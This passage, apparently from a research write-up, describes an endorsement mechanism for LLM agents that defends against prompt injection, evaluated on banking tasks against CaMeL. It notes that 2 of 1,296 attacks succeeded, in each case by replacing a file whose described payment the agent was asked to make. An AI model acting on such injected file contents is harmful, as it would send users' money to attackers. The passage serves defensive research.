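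Garby and colleagues address the policies themselves. Their agent's program can endorse an untrusted value, explicitly declaring it trustworthy for a particular use. The planner decides what to endorse before any untrusted text arrives, and a reviewer can find every endorsement in the program. With endorsement allowed, the agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies off, and only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Forbidding endorsement blocked the attack but also made the genuine payment impossible.
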